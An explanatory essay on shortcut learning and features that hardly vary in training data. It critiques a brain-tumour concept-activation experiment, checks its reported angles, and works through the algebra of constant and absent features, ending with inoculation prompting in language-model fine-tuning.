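# Features that hardly vary in training data: why networks come to rely on them, and when a concept's influence can be measured

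## Background on features that do not vary and what measuring influence means

A neural network that classifies images learns from a fixed collection of examples, and some properties may hardly vary across them. Suppose a hospital trains a network to find brain tumours, and nearly all the tumours in its training scans are large. The network is then given a scan with a small tumour and outputs "no tumour". It may have come to depend on size, or the tumour may have been hard to see. Test scans from the same collection would contain too few small tumours to show which explanation is right.

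Here, a *feature* is any property of an input that can take different values, such as size. A *concept*, such as "large tumour", is a feature that a person names and defines through examples.

### How a classifier learns

The simplest classifier is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use as the way into neural networks. It multiplies each input value by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. The sum is the *logit*:

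z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the logit z into a probability for the class in question. A logit of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a positive logit gives a higher one.

Training means finding good weights. A *loss* measures how wrong the classifier is on an example, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. In the textbook's example, a classifier gives a film review a 0.70 probability of being positive. The loss is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that measure how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its slope, across the training examples.

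In logistic regression, the slope for a weight is the error (the predicted probability minus the true label) multiplied by the input value that the weight acts on. Jurafsky and Martin work through one step with two inputs, 3 and 2, a true label of 1, and all weights at zero. The predicted probability is 0.5, so the error is −0.5 and the slopes are −1.5 and −1.0. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.15 and 0.10. If the second input had been 0, its weight would not have changed, however large the error.

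A neural network stacks many such units in layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, describe each unit as taking a weighted sum of its inputs and passing it through a non-linear function. A layer's outputs, called its *activations*, form a vector that the next layer takes as input. The last layer is in effect a logistic regression on what the earlier layers compute. The weights start at small random values. The inputs to an image network are pixels and don't include a number for tumour size, so if the network uses size, it has to derive it from the pixels.

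### Shortcut learning

Gradient descent lowers the loss in any way the data allow, including ways the designers did not intend. Researchers usually call the unintended cases *shortcut learning*. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) describes shortcuts as spurious rules that hold in the training data but fail in the real world.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal definition. They split an input into a core part and a spurious part, and the spurious part has to meet two conditions:

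- In training, it carries information about the label that the core part lacks.
- In deployment, it carries no such information.

Shortcut learning then means that a predictor relies on the spurious part. In the paper's own example, models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. When the test problems' numerical values were stretched in a way that leaves both algorithms' behaviour unchanged, the model's R², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both the original and the stretched problems. Part of the 0.85 had therefore come from information irrelevant to the task, and ordinary testing had not revealed this.

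This definition excludes some features that do not vary. A feature with one value in all the training data carries no information about the label, so it cannot meet the first condition, and a network that depended on it would not count as having learned a shortcut. Tumour size can meet the condition if every tumour in training is large and the healthy scans have none, but only where the core feature leaves some doubt about the label. Size adds nothing if tumour tissue is always plainly visible, but it might add a good deal in blurred scans.

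Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, start from the model's answers instead. They look at pairs of inputs that agree in one of two features and differ in the other. For example, a healthy scan and a scan with a small tumour differ in whether a tumour is present but agree in having no large mass. A model that gives both the same answer is following the mass and not the tumour. If every tumour in a collection is large, the collection contains no such pair, so their measure cannot be computed from it. They also require a feature to take as many values as there are classes, which rules out any feature with a single value.

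From here on, *spurious reliance* means that a network's output depends on a feature that predicts the label in training but may not predict it elsewhere.

### Four ways for a feature to lack variation

"Hardly varies" can describe quite different collections of data, and training does not treat them alike. The table gives a tumour-size version of each.

| Situation | Tumour-size version | Comparison missing from training |
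|---|---|---|
| Constant in all the data | The task is to tell benign from malignant tumours, and every scan has a large tumour | Large against small, in either class |
| Absent from all the data | The task is to detect tumours, and those in the scans are medium or large; the concept in question is "small tumour" | Small tumour against anything else |
| Constant within one class | Every scan labelled "tumour" has a large tumour, and the healthy scans have none | Large against small among tumour scans |
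| Varies in only a few examples | Of every hundred tumour scans, ninety-five have a large tumour and five a small one | None, but the comparison rests on few scans |

An *always-present feature* has the same value in every training example, or in every example of one class. *Skewed training data* are data in which one value is far more common than the others. The same dataset can fit more than one description, depending on the feature in question. If all the tumours in a set of scans are large and the other scans are healthy, "large tumour" is constant within a class and "small tumour" is absent.

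Research on distribution shift, the difference between training data and the data a model meets in use, makes similar distinctions. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) distinguishes spurious correlation, where a feature correlates with the label only in training; low-data drift, where some values of the feature are rare in training; and unseen data shift, where some values are missing from training. Its definition of unseen data shift requires several values of the feature in training, because a model can then learn to ignore the differences between them, so it excludes features that have only one value in training. *Change is Hard* (2023) uses a similar scheme and describes the case of missing values as harder but also more common in real data.

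Real medical datasets can contain features that do not vary. *BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the contents of MSD-Pancreas, a public set of 281 CT scans that all contain a tumour. Tumour size does vary, with 171 large tumours and 110 small ones. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 tumour-detection models on 85,355 scans from six other patient cohorts and found that small tumours were among the cases the models handled worst. This result is consistent with spurious reliance on size, but a model without such reliance would also be expected to do worse on small tumours, because they occupy fewer pixels and so provide less information.

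### Response and learned influence

Accuracy on small tumours is thus a poor guide to what a network depends on. A more direct approach is to change a feature of the input and measure the *response*, which is the change in the trained network's output, whatever the cause of that change. The logit is often a better output to record than the probability, because the sigmoid flattens towards its ends. Raising the logit from −1 to 1 moves the probability from 0.27 to 0.73, whereas raising it from 4 to 6 moves the probability only from 0.98 to just under 1.

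A response does not have to reflect anything in the training data. The *learned influence* of a feature is the part of the response that the training data determined, so it recurs when the network is retrained from different random starting weights.

He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, work out the simplest case in which the two come apart. Take a linear model with two inputs,

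f(x, y) = wₓx + w_y y,

and let y equal 0 in every training example. The product w_y y is then always 0, so the loss is the same whatever w_y is. The slope for w_y is zero, and gradient descent leaves w_y at its random starting value. Now present an input with y = 1. The output shifts by exactly that starting value. If the weight happened to start at 0.3, the response is 0.3; if a second run started it at −0.2, the response is −0.2, although both runs used the same data and fit them equally well. The response is real in each case, and the learned influence is zero. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) reaches the same result for a linear model trained by a continuous version of gradient descent: in directions to which the training inputs contribute nothing, the weights keep their random starting values for all time.

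Something similar happens in nonlinear networks. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The first accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones, and the second also requires the brackets to be properly nested. Strings with equal counts but wrong nesting never appeared in training. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on data like the training data. On 1,000 strings of the kind missing from training, some models accepted nearly all and others rejected most. Among models with two or three layers, the random seed partly determined which rule a model followed.

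The same experiment also shows a limit of using recurrence to test for learned influence. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, followed the counting rule whatever its seed, even though the data fitted the nesting rule just as well. Recurrence across random starts therefore rules out the luck of the starting weights, but the network's design or the training method may still have determined which rule the models learned. A *retrained control* isolates the data's effect by changing only the data. It is a second network, trained in the same way on data in which the feature does vary.

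*Underspecification* is the general term for training that leaves such choices open. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports image models whose behaviour under stress tests differed substantially when only the random seed changed. It also finds underspecification in two medical imaging models designed for real use. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats variation between seeds as a reason to require stronger evidence before declaring one medical imaging model better than another.

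### The two claims

In *Developing Explainable Machine Learning Model using Augmented Concept Activation Vector*, Hassanpour, Oztoprak and colleagues (2024) discuss an experiment in which they pasted tumours of different sizes into healthy brain scans. They make two relevant claims in that discussion.

One claim is that a network comes to rely on a hardly varying feature as a dependable cue. Because most tumours in the training scans were large, they write, the model "learned to treat large tumor size as a consistent feature". This combines a claim about behaviour, that the output depends on size, with a claim about its cause, that the skewed training data produced the dependence. The dependence could have another cause, since a network trained on an even mixture of sizes might also give small tumours a lower logit. Only a comparison with such a network could show how much of the effect is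 due to the skew.

They also claim that a concept's influence can be measured only if the concept appears in training, and they call it "crucial to ensure the presence" of the chosen concepts during training. This matters because people who study a network can choose concepts that its training data never contained. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the concept activation vector, a direction in a layer's activations that separates examples of a concept from other examples. The user picks those examples independently of the training task and data, as *FastCAV* (2025) points out.

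This second claim has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, no number can be obtained for a concept that was missing from training. A single procedure that returned a value would refute this. On the weak reading, a number can be obtained, but it does not describe anything the network learned, so in the terms above there is a response but no learned influence.

The weak reading is harder to test, because a concept can be missing from the training data while its components are present. A small tumour may share its texture and edges with the large tumours in the training data. If so, the data may have determined the network's response to small tumours without containing any, and retrained networks would respond the same way. An input that was zero in every example has no such overlap with the data. Whether the data determined the response to a missing concept therefore depends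 largely on whether its components appeared in the training examples.

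## The brain-tumour experiment behind the claim

Hassanpour and colleagues released the paper behind both claims in December 2024. They published a version with the same tables and inferences in the journal *Computer Science* in October 2025, and no follow-up experiment seems to have appeared since.

### The augmented concept activation vector

The paper proposes a method, the *augmented concept activation vector* (ACAV), for measuring how much a visual pattern contributes to a network's decisions. "Augmented" means that the researcher adds the pattern to an existing image. The procedure has five steps:

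1. Train a classifier on ordinary labelled images.
2. Run test images of each class through it, keep the ones it classifies correctly, and average their activations in the layer before the output. The result is one *reference vector* of 64 numbers for each class.
3. Take a correctly classified image that lacks the concept, such as a healthy scan, and paste the concept into it.
4. Run the altered image through the same network and compare its activations with those of the original image, or with the reference vectors.
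5. Repeat this for a set of images, average the deviations, and count the images that changed class.

For the comparison with the original image, the formula is

ΔV = (1/n) Σ |V′ᵢ − Vᵢ|,

where Vᵢ is the activation vector of image i before pasting and V′ᵢ the vector afterwards. For the comparison with the reference vectors, Hassanpour and colleagues use the angle θ between two vectors u and v, which follows from their cosine similarity:

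cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

At an angle of 0 degrees, the two vectors have their activations in the same proportions. The angle does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so it does not determine the logit. Doubling every activation leaves the angle unchanged but doubles the weighted sum that goes into the logit.

ACAV is a form of *insertion test*, in which the researcher adds, removes or resizes a feature in an input, leaves the rest alone, and records how the output changes. Hassanpour and colleagues use the term "concept activation vector" for the activations of the altered image. An ordinary concept activation vector is a direction fitted to separate examples of a concept from other examples. ACAV fits no such direction, so it needs no second classifier and no separate collection of concept examples.

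The paper's rate of class changes is ambiguous. The paper defines it as the number of images that changed class divided by the number that kept their class. In one experiment it reports a rate of 80%, which probably means that 80% of the images changed. Under the paper's own definition, it would mean that four images changed for every five that did not, or only about 44% of the total.

### The retinal experiment

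Hassanpour and colleagues first tried the method on photographs of the retina. They trained a small convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, to tell healthy eyes from those with severe diabetic eye disease. They then pasted signs of the disease (bleeding, fatty dots, and pale patches called cotton-wool spots) into sets of 50 images.

More pasted material moved the activations further. The paper's measure for healthy images started at 0.864 and fell to 0.831 with one cotton-wool spot and 0.797 with several. With bleeding, it fell to 0.808 and 0.759. In another test, images with pasted bleeding lay 6 degrees from the diabetic reference vector and 42 to 44 degrees from the healthy one. Images with only fatty dots and cotton-wool spots lay 11 to 26 degrees from the diabetic reference, and the 80% figure refers to these images. The network classified every image with the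 combined patterns as diabetic.

Hassanpour and colleagues link the weaker effect of the dots and spots to how the disease develops, since those signs rarely occur without bleeding. They later reason the same way about tumour size, arguing that a pattern has less effect because it rarely appeared in that form in the training data. But several spots had a larger effect than one, even though the network and its training data were the same, so the amount of pasted material matters as well as the kind.

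Some details of the set-up are unclear. The paper describes its source, a public collection called RFMiD, as 3,200 images in five classes of diabetic disease. *LiteFeatNet*, which uses the same collection, describes it as covering 46 retinal conditions, with 632 images of diabetic retinopathy. The network's output layer has five neurons in one passage and a single softmax neuron in another. A softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a single neuron would output 1 for every image. The paper's cut-offs, above 0.6 for healthy and below 0.4 for diabetic, could not then separate healthy images from diabetic ones. The brain experiment used a network with the same structure.

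### The brain experiment

The brain data were 253 MRI scans from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. According to *TumorDetNet*, which uses the same collection, 155 of the scans show a tumour and 98 do not. Hassanpour and colleagues cut tumours out of some scans, scaled them to three sizes, and pasted them into healthy scans. They report the following average angles and classifications:

| Pasted tumour | Angle to healthy reference | Angle to diagnosed reference | Classified as "tumour" |
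|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14° | 31° | A small subset |
| Medium | 29° | 9° | Not reported |
| Large | 47° | 3° | All |

The classifications are the clearest evidence that the network's output depended on tumour size. The strength of the effect is harder to judge, because the paper does not state how many healthy scans received a tumour, how many of the small tumours the network detected, or how large the small tumours were.

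There are also no angles for healthy scans without a pasted tumour. Ordinary healthy scans vary around the healthy average, so 14 degrees may be no more than the usual scatter. The retinal figures suggest this scatter can be wide. If the starting value of 0.864 is a cosine similarity to the healthy reference, unaltered images lie about 30 degrees from it.

The paper also doesn't report the network's accuracy. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, trained several networks on the same 253 scans and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Guessing would score 0.5. A small network of their own design scored 0.650 on 76 scans held out from the collection and 0.294, well below guessing, on a different collection. VGG-16, a larger standard network, scored 0.841 and 0.867 on the same two tests. The network in the tumour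 experiment may have done better than their small one, but a network of its size, trained on so few scans, could easily depend on something other than tumours.

### A consistency check on the angles

The angles can also be checked against one another. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, sets out the rule: the angle between two vectors is at most the sum of their angles to any third vector, and at least the difference. Let H be the healthy reference, D the diagnosed reference and x the activations of an altered scan. Then

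|θ(x, H) − θ(x, D)| ≤ θ(H, D) ≤ θ(x, H) + θ(x, D).

Each row of the brain table therefore limits how far apart the two references can be:

| Pasted tumour | References at least | References at most |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 − 14 = 17° | 14 + 31 = 45° |
| Medium | 29 − 9 = 20° | 29 + 9 = 38° |
| Large | 47 − 3 = 44° | 47 + 3 = 50° |

The medium row implies that the references are at most 38 degrees apart, but the large row implies that they are at least 44 degrees apart, so no fixed pair of references can fit both rows.

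Neither rounding nor averaging over images explains the conflict. Rounding to a whole degree changes an angle by at most half a degree, so each limit can move by at most one degree, to 39 and 43. The rule holds for every image and the references stay the same, so it also holds for angles averaged over images. If Hassanpour and colleagues instead averaged the cosines and then converted the result to an angle, the corresponding rule for straight-line distances gives limits of 38.4 and 43.7 degrees.

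The calculation assumes that both angles in a row are averages over the same images, and that all the rows use the same references and the same layer. One of these assumptions may be false, or the table may contain a misprint. For example, the angle to the healthy reference may cover only the images that the network still classified as healthy. The layers may also be mixed up. In the retinal table, every angle to the healthy reference is labelled with one layer and every angle to the diabetic reference with another. If those labels are wrong and each successive pair of rows belongs to one layer, the retinal table contains a similar conflict, because the angles for bleeding imply that the references are at most 48 degrees apart and the angles for the combined patterns imply that they are at least 55 degrees apart.

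The rise from 14 to 29 to 47 degrees therefore cannot safely be read as movement along a single scale. The classifications do not depend on the reference vectors, so this problem does not affect them.

### Whether skewed training data caused the size effect

Hassanpour and colleagues blame the skew towards large tumours in their training data, but neither version of the paper reports the distribution of tumour sizes. The method even includes a measure that could have summarised it, the entropy

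H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the proportion of examples with pattern i. With natural logarithms, an even split between large and small tumours gives 0.69, and a split of ninety-five to five gives 0.20. The paper contains no entropy value for any of its data.

Small tumours cover fewer pixels, and that alone could produce the effect, so finding that most of the tumours were large would not show that the skew caused it. Suppose that a network starts from a bias of −4 and adds 0.5 to the logit for every patch of a scan that has tumour texture. A tumour that covers 4 patches gives a logit of −2 and a probability of 0.12. One that covers 16 patches gives a logit of 4 and a probability of 0.98. The output depends heavily on size although no part of the network measures size, and training on an even mixture of sizes could produce such a network. The mixture might still matter, because small tumours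 in training would push the bias upwards.

Research on other lesions suggests that small ones often remain hard to detect when the training data change. *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer in Cerebral Microbleed Generation and Segmentation* (2026) reports how often networks found very small bleeds in the brain. The smallest bleeds had the lowest detection rate with all five training sets, which differed in size and in whether the examples were real or synthetic. With the largest real set, the network found 68% of bleeds under 15 cubic millimetres and 95% of those over 40. The 68% estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 42% to 91%, and small bleeds may have been scarce in every training set.

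Small lesions can also have little effect on training even when they are common, because each covers few pixels. Gokmen, Damron and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion Detection in CT with Frozen Self-Distilled Features*, tested detectors on 3,983 lesions, of which 81.6% were under 6 millimetres across. They point out that a lesion only a few patches wide contributes no more to the usual pretraining signal than the tissue around it. When they changed the pretraining to put more emphasis on lesion patches, detection improved mainly for lesions under 6 millimetres.

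A size effect is not inevitable, though. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) divides lesions by size into three groups with equal numbers of lesions and reports similar accuracy in all three. That model outlined lesions rather than deciding whether a scan contained one, but the result is evidence against small size being a sufficient explanation.

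The explanation that Hassanpour and colleagues propose is also possible in principle. *Brain Metastasis Segmentation Network Trained with Robustness to Annotations* (2020) describes networks trained on brain scans with half of the lesion labels removed, either at random or by size. The network trained with labels removed by size missed every lesion under 4.8 millimetres, while the other network did better on small lesions. The same share of labels was missing in both cases, so the difference came from which lesions were unlabelled. However, the unlabelled lesions were still in the scans, so the networks were trained to treat them as normal tissue. A collection with few small tumours would not train a network to do this, and its effect could be much weaker.

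The way Hassanpour and colleagues made the images may also help explain their results. Shrinking a picture of a tumour merges neighbouring pixels and removes fine texture. At a quarter of the original width, each remaining pixel stands for sixteen. The brain scans already had low resolution, so a shrunken tumour may have lost the texture that the network used, while a real tumour of the same size would have kept more of it.

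Pasting can also leave a visible edge where the tumour meets the new background. A large tumour has a longer edge, so a network that responded to the edge would appear to respond to tumour size. The pasted tissue may also carry traces of its original scan. Vangala and colleagues list interpolation artefacts, brightness and framing as signals that a network can pick up without using anatomy. In a larger collection of 7,023 brain images, they used properties such as file size and image dimensions to predict whether a file showed a tumour, with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. This was possible because the healthy images and the tumour images came from different sources. That figure is not for the 253 scans, but nearly half of those scans also appear in the larger collection. If the smaller collection mixes sources in a similar way, a large pasted tumour would carry more of the traces associated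 with the label "tumour".

Hassanpour and colleagues add that a domain expert found their results consistent with what practitioners observe. This does not favour skewed training data over the other explanations, since practitioners would also expect small tumours to be harder to detect. The experiment supports the claim that this network's classifications depended on the size of the pasted tumours, but it is a conjecture that skewed training data caused the dependence. The paper has no retrained control, which could distinguish between the explanations.

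### Whether the concept has to be present in training

The advice to make sure the chosen concepts appear in the training data has even less support. It comes directly after the brain results, but the experiment did not compare a network trained on examples of a concept with one trained without them. Hassanpour and colleagues report results from only one brain network, and they describe its training tumours as predominantly large, so some may have been small.

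The procedure Hassanpour and colleagues used needs only a trained network and a picture to paste, so it would give a number in either case. It can produce an angle for a small tumour or for a shape that has never appeared in any brain scan. This rules out the strong reading of the claim. The weak reading, that such a number reflects nothing the network learned, could still be true. To test it, they would have had to train the brain network several times from different random starting weights and check whether the angles of 14 and 31 degrees recurred.

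## What training does with a feature that never varies

The tumour experiment used a single network, so it could not show how a lack of variation affects training. In small models, the arithmetic is simple enough to follow throughout training. When a feature is always zero, training never changes its weight, but when it is fixed at any other value, the weight comes to act as part of the bias.

### A constant feature acts as a second bias

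Take a logistic regression with the logit

z = b + wc + vx,

where x is an ordinary feature that varies and c is the value of a feature that is the same in every training example. Write p for the predicted probability and y for the true label, so that the error is p − y. The bias b in effect acts on an input of 1. Averaged over the training examples, the slopes are

slope for b = mean(p − y)
slope for w = c × mean(p − y).

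Every step therefore changes w by c times as much as it changes b. If both start at zero, w = cb throughout training. The data determine only the total intercept, B = b + wc, and substituting w = cb gives

b = B/(1 + c²) and wc = c²B/(1 + c²).

The constant feature ends up with a share c²/(1 + c²) of the intercept, although it carries no information about the label.

Suppose that 90% of the training examples are positive and x is uninformative. The best the model can do is to output 0.90 every time, so B = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20. Setting the feature to zero after training then has these effects:

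| Value of c in training | Feature's share of B | Logit without the feature | Probability without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.76 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.22 | 0.55 |

All three models output 0.90 on every example that contains the feature. Every example in a test set from the same source contains it, so the models' results on that test set will be identical.

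The value of c depends partly on how the data is coded. Coding "large" as 1 and "small" as 0 makes c equal to 1 in a dataset where every example is large, and the opposite coding makes it 0. Many practitioners also subtract each feature's average before training, which makes c zero for every constant feature. In a deep network, c corresponds to how strongly an earlier layer responds to the feature, and nobody sets that directly.

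The feature's share also depends on the training method. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent slopes. This cancels the factor c, so w = b and the share becomes c/(1 + c). At c = 3, the share is 75% instead of 90%.

Random starting weights add a remainder. Under plain gradient descent the combination w − cb never changes, because a step that adds some amount to b adds c times that amount to w. With starting values b₀ and w₀, the feature's final contribution to the logit is

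c²B/(1 + c²) + c(w₀ − cb₀)/(1 + c²).

The first term is the learned influence, which is the same in every run. The second depends on the random starting values. With c = 1 and b₀ = 0, a starting weight of 0.3 gives a contribution of 1.25, and a starting weight of −0.2 gives 1.00. The contributions differ somewhat in size but have the same sign.

### When the reliance disappears

If the classes are balanced and x is uninformative, the intercept B is ln 1 = 0. Training that starts from zero weights then gives the constant feature no weight.

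Even with balanced classes, a model can rely on a constant feature, because an informative x can make the intercept nonzero. Let x be 1 in 90% of the positive examples and in 10% of the negative ones, and 0 otherwise. With equal classes, the correct probability is 0.10 when x = 0, so B = −2.20. With c = 1, the constant feature lowers the logit by 1.10. Removing it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.25 when x = 0, and from 0.90 to 0.96 when x = 1. If x took the values −1 and 1 instead, the intercept would be zero and the model would not rely on the constant feature. The feature's effect has the same sign as the intercept, which may not be the sign its meaning would suggest.

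Penalising w but not b also removes the reliance. Suppose we add (k/2)w² to the loss. Moving some of the intercept from w to b leaves every training prediction unchanged and makes the penalty smaller, so the best solution has w = 0 and b = B. Training can take a long time to reach it. Once the predictions fit, each step shrinks w by a fraction of about ηk/(1 + c²), where η is the step size. With η and k both 0.01 and c = 1, w halves about every 14,000 steps.

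A penalty on both weights, by contrast, removes the random remainder but leaves the feature's share in place. For a given B, b² + w² is smallest when w = cb, which is the split that gradient descent reaches even without the penalty.

A network without biases is the extreme case, since any intercept has to come from the inputs. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, trained such a network to detect a green pixel. They generated 20,000 small images, each with 8 to 12 non-green pixels, and added one green pixel to half of them. The number of non-green pixels had the same distribution in both classes, so these pixels did not help distinguish the classes.

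The network still used the non-green pixels. Its output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight on a channel that responded to red and blue and a negative weight on a channel that responded to green. The non-green pixels supplied a steady positive input that served as an intercept, and a green pixel cancelled it. The output needed an intercept even though the classes were balanced, because "no green" corresponds to an input of zero. The output for "green pixel" had weights of opposite signs and different sizes, so non-green pixels lowered it. For an entirely black image, both outputs of such a network are zero, which favours neither class, although the correct answer is "no green pixel".

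This result shows that the effect can occur, but not how often. Training did not always converge, and Hesse and colleagues report the best of five runs. They suggest that background statistics in natural images could supply a baseline in the same way, but did not test this. Most image networks also have bias terms, which would provide some of the intercept.

### A feature that is constant within one class

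In the tumour-detection example, size varies across the whole collection but never among the tumours. The same algebra applies, with the weight for tumour tissue in place of the bias.

Let t be 1 for a tumour scan and 0 for a healthy one, and let s be c for a large tumour and 0 otherwise. The logit is

z = b + vt + ws.

In training, s always equals ct, so the slope for w is c times the slope for v. If both weights start at zero, then w = cv. The total effect of a tumour is V = v + wc, and size again accounts for c²/(1 + c²) of it. For a small tumour, with t = 1 and s = 0, the effect is only v = V/(1 + c²).

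Suppose one label in ten is wrong in each class, so that the best probabilities are 0.10 for healthy scans and 0.90 for scans with a large tumour. The corresponding logits are −2.20 and 2.20, and V is 4.39. With c = 1, a small tumour adds 2.20 to the healthy logit, bringing it to 0 and the probability to 0.50. With c = 3, the probability is 0.15. Balancing the classes does not prevent this, and neither does exempting the bias from the penalty.

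This is one way Hassanpour and colleagues could be right about their network. In the model, a small tumour produces the full tissue signal and no size signal, but in a real scan it would probably produce less of both than a large tumour would. The network also has to construct both signals from pixels.

Hesse and colleagues tested a much starker version with photographs of skin lesions. They pasted a colourful patch into every benign training image and into no malignant one. The training set had 1,168 images, with equal classes, and they averaged the results over five runs:

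| Patches in the test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| On benign images only, as in training | 0.99 |
| On none | 0.51 |
| On malignant images only | 0.02 |

On images without patches, the network labelled almost everything malignant. It classified 99% of the malignant images correctly but only 4% of the benign ones. Networks that Hesse and colleagues trained without patches scored 0.81 on the same images, so the difference came from the training data. However, the patch was an unusually strong cue. It predicted the label perfectly, while the networks that could use only the lesions were wrong about one time in five. Tumour size adds far less information when the tumour is already easy to see.

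### A feature that is absent from training

If c = 0, the weight keeps its random starting value, as in the two-input example from He and colleagues. The later response to the feature is then as likely to be positive as negative.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, give the general result for linear models that minimise squared error. Their starting point is the matrix XXᵀ, which holds the summed products of every pair of input features across the training examples. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of inputs, and each eigenvalue λ measures how far the training inputs extend along its direction. Let a(t) be the component of the weights along one direction at time t, and a* its correct value. Leaving out noise in the labels,

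a(t) − a* = (a(0) − a*) e^(−λt/τ),

where τ sets the speed of training. When λ is zero, the exponential stays at 1 and the weight never leaves a(0). Advani and Saxe call the set of such directions the *frozen subspace*.

The matrix measures how far a feature's values are from zero, not how much they vary around their average. A feature that is always 3 therefore has a non-zero entry, and training can change its weight. Adding a bias, which acts as another constant input, creates one frozen direction, the combination w − cb from the logistic example.

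Frozen directions are common. A linear model with more weights than training examples has at least one frozen direction for each extra weight, so a model with 1,000 weights and 250 examples has at least 750. Most of these are combinations of input values that nobody would think to name. Advani and Saxe find the same effect in a network with a fixed random first layer. When the network has more hidden units than examples, training does not change the weights along the surplus directions.

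Each frozen direction adds two amounts to the expected error on new inputs. One comes from the correct weight the model never learned, and the other comes from the random starting weight it kept, so small starting weights reduce only the second.

Weight decay shrinks weights even where the data have no effect on them. With a step size and a decay strength of 0.01 each, a starting weight of 0.3 falls to about 0.11 after 10,000 steps. The response is weaker, but its sign still depends on the random starting weight. *Minnorm training* (Bansal, Advani and colleagues, 2018) goes further, with a method that looks for the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. In deep linear networks, this method shrank the frozen weights, and the networks generalised as well as ones with the frozen part removed. Networks trained until they reached the smallest weights would all give a response near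 zero to an absent feature. Their agreement would come from the training method, since the data contain no information about the feature.

### Unseen concepts made of seen parts

A feature that is exactly zero throughout training is easy to define for a linear model but harder to find in a deep network. A concept that never appeared in the training images usually consists of edges, colours and textures that did appear, and the network already has weights for those.

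Let u be the change in the last hidden layer's activations when someone adds the new concept to an image. The logit changes by w · u, which splits into two parts:

w · u = w · u_seen + w · u_unseen.

Here u_seen lies in directions the training activations covered, and u_unseen lies in the frozen ones. Suppose the concept shifts three activations by 2, 1 and 1. Training set the first two weights to 0.8 and −0.3, but the third unit was inactive on every training image, so its weight kept its initial value. If that value was 0.1, the response is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4. If it was −0.1, the response is 1.2. Nearly all of the response comes from trained weights, even though the concept is new.

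The network would give this same response to any image with the same edges and textures, so the response is neither noise nor knowledge of the concept. The split is exact only for the last layer, because the earlier layers determine u and have their own starting weights.

Another experiment by Hesse and colleagues shows how systematic these responses can be. They took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and studied individual channels of the final layer before classification. For each channel, they selected the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch from another photograph into a random corner of each. Some patches were random, and others had activated the channel especially strongly or weakly.

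| Pasted patch | Mean activation, VGG19 | Mean activation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

ImageNet photographs don't usually have a square of another photograph in the corner. The networks' response depended on what was in the patch and not only on this oddity, because random patches had less effect than selected ones. The selected patches also affected the final prediction. In a further test on ResNet-50, eight of the least activating patches for an image's most important channel changed the predicted class in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for eight random patches.

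Hesse and colleagues tested trained networks and did not retrain them from other starting weights, so their experiment does not measure learned influence directly. It does make it implausible that the networks' responses to unfamiliar combinations come mostly from the starting weights they happened to have. On the weak reading of the claim about missing concepts, a score for such a concept describes nothing the network learned. That reading is therefore safe only for the part of the concept that has no counterpart in the training data.

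### Fine-tuning with one fixed prompt

Researchers can test the constant-feature case at a much larger scale in language models. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. When every example begins with the same *system prompt*, a text that comes before the user's request, the prompt is a constant feature. If it acts as a second bias, removing it should remove part of what the model learned during fine-tuning.

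*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) turned this into a technique in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training and drop the request afterwards. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and every example began with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Once the prompt was removed, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English.

There are two reasons to expect this. The prompt and the bias share the intercept, and a model that can already follow the instruction makes few errors on the requested behaviour, so training has little to change. The logistic model can represent both effects. With B = 2.20 and c = 1, training without the prompt puts the whole intercept into the bias, and the probability of the behaviour is 0.90. After training with an unrelated prompt, whose weight starts at zero, the probability is 0.75 when the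 prompt is removed. If the prompt asks for the behaviour and its weight starts at 2.0, only 0.20 remains to be learned. Half of that goes into the bias, so the probability without the prompt is 0.52.

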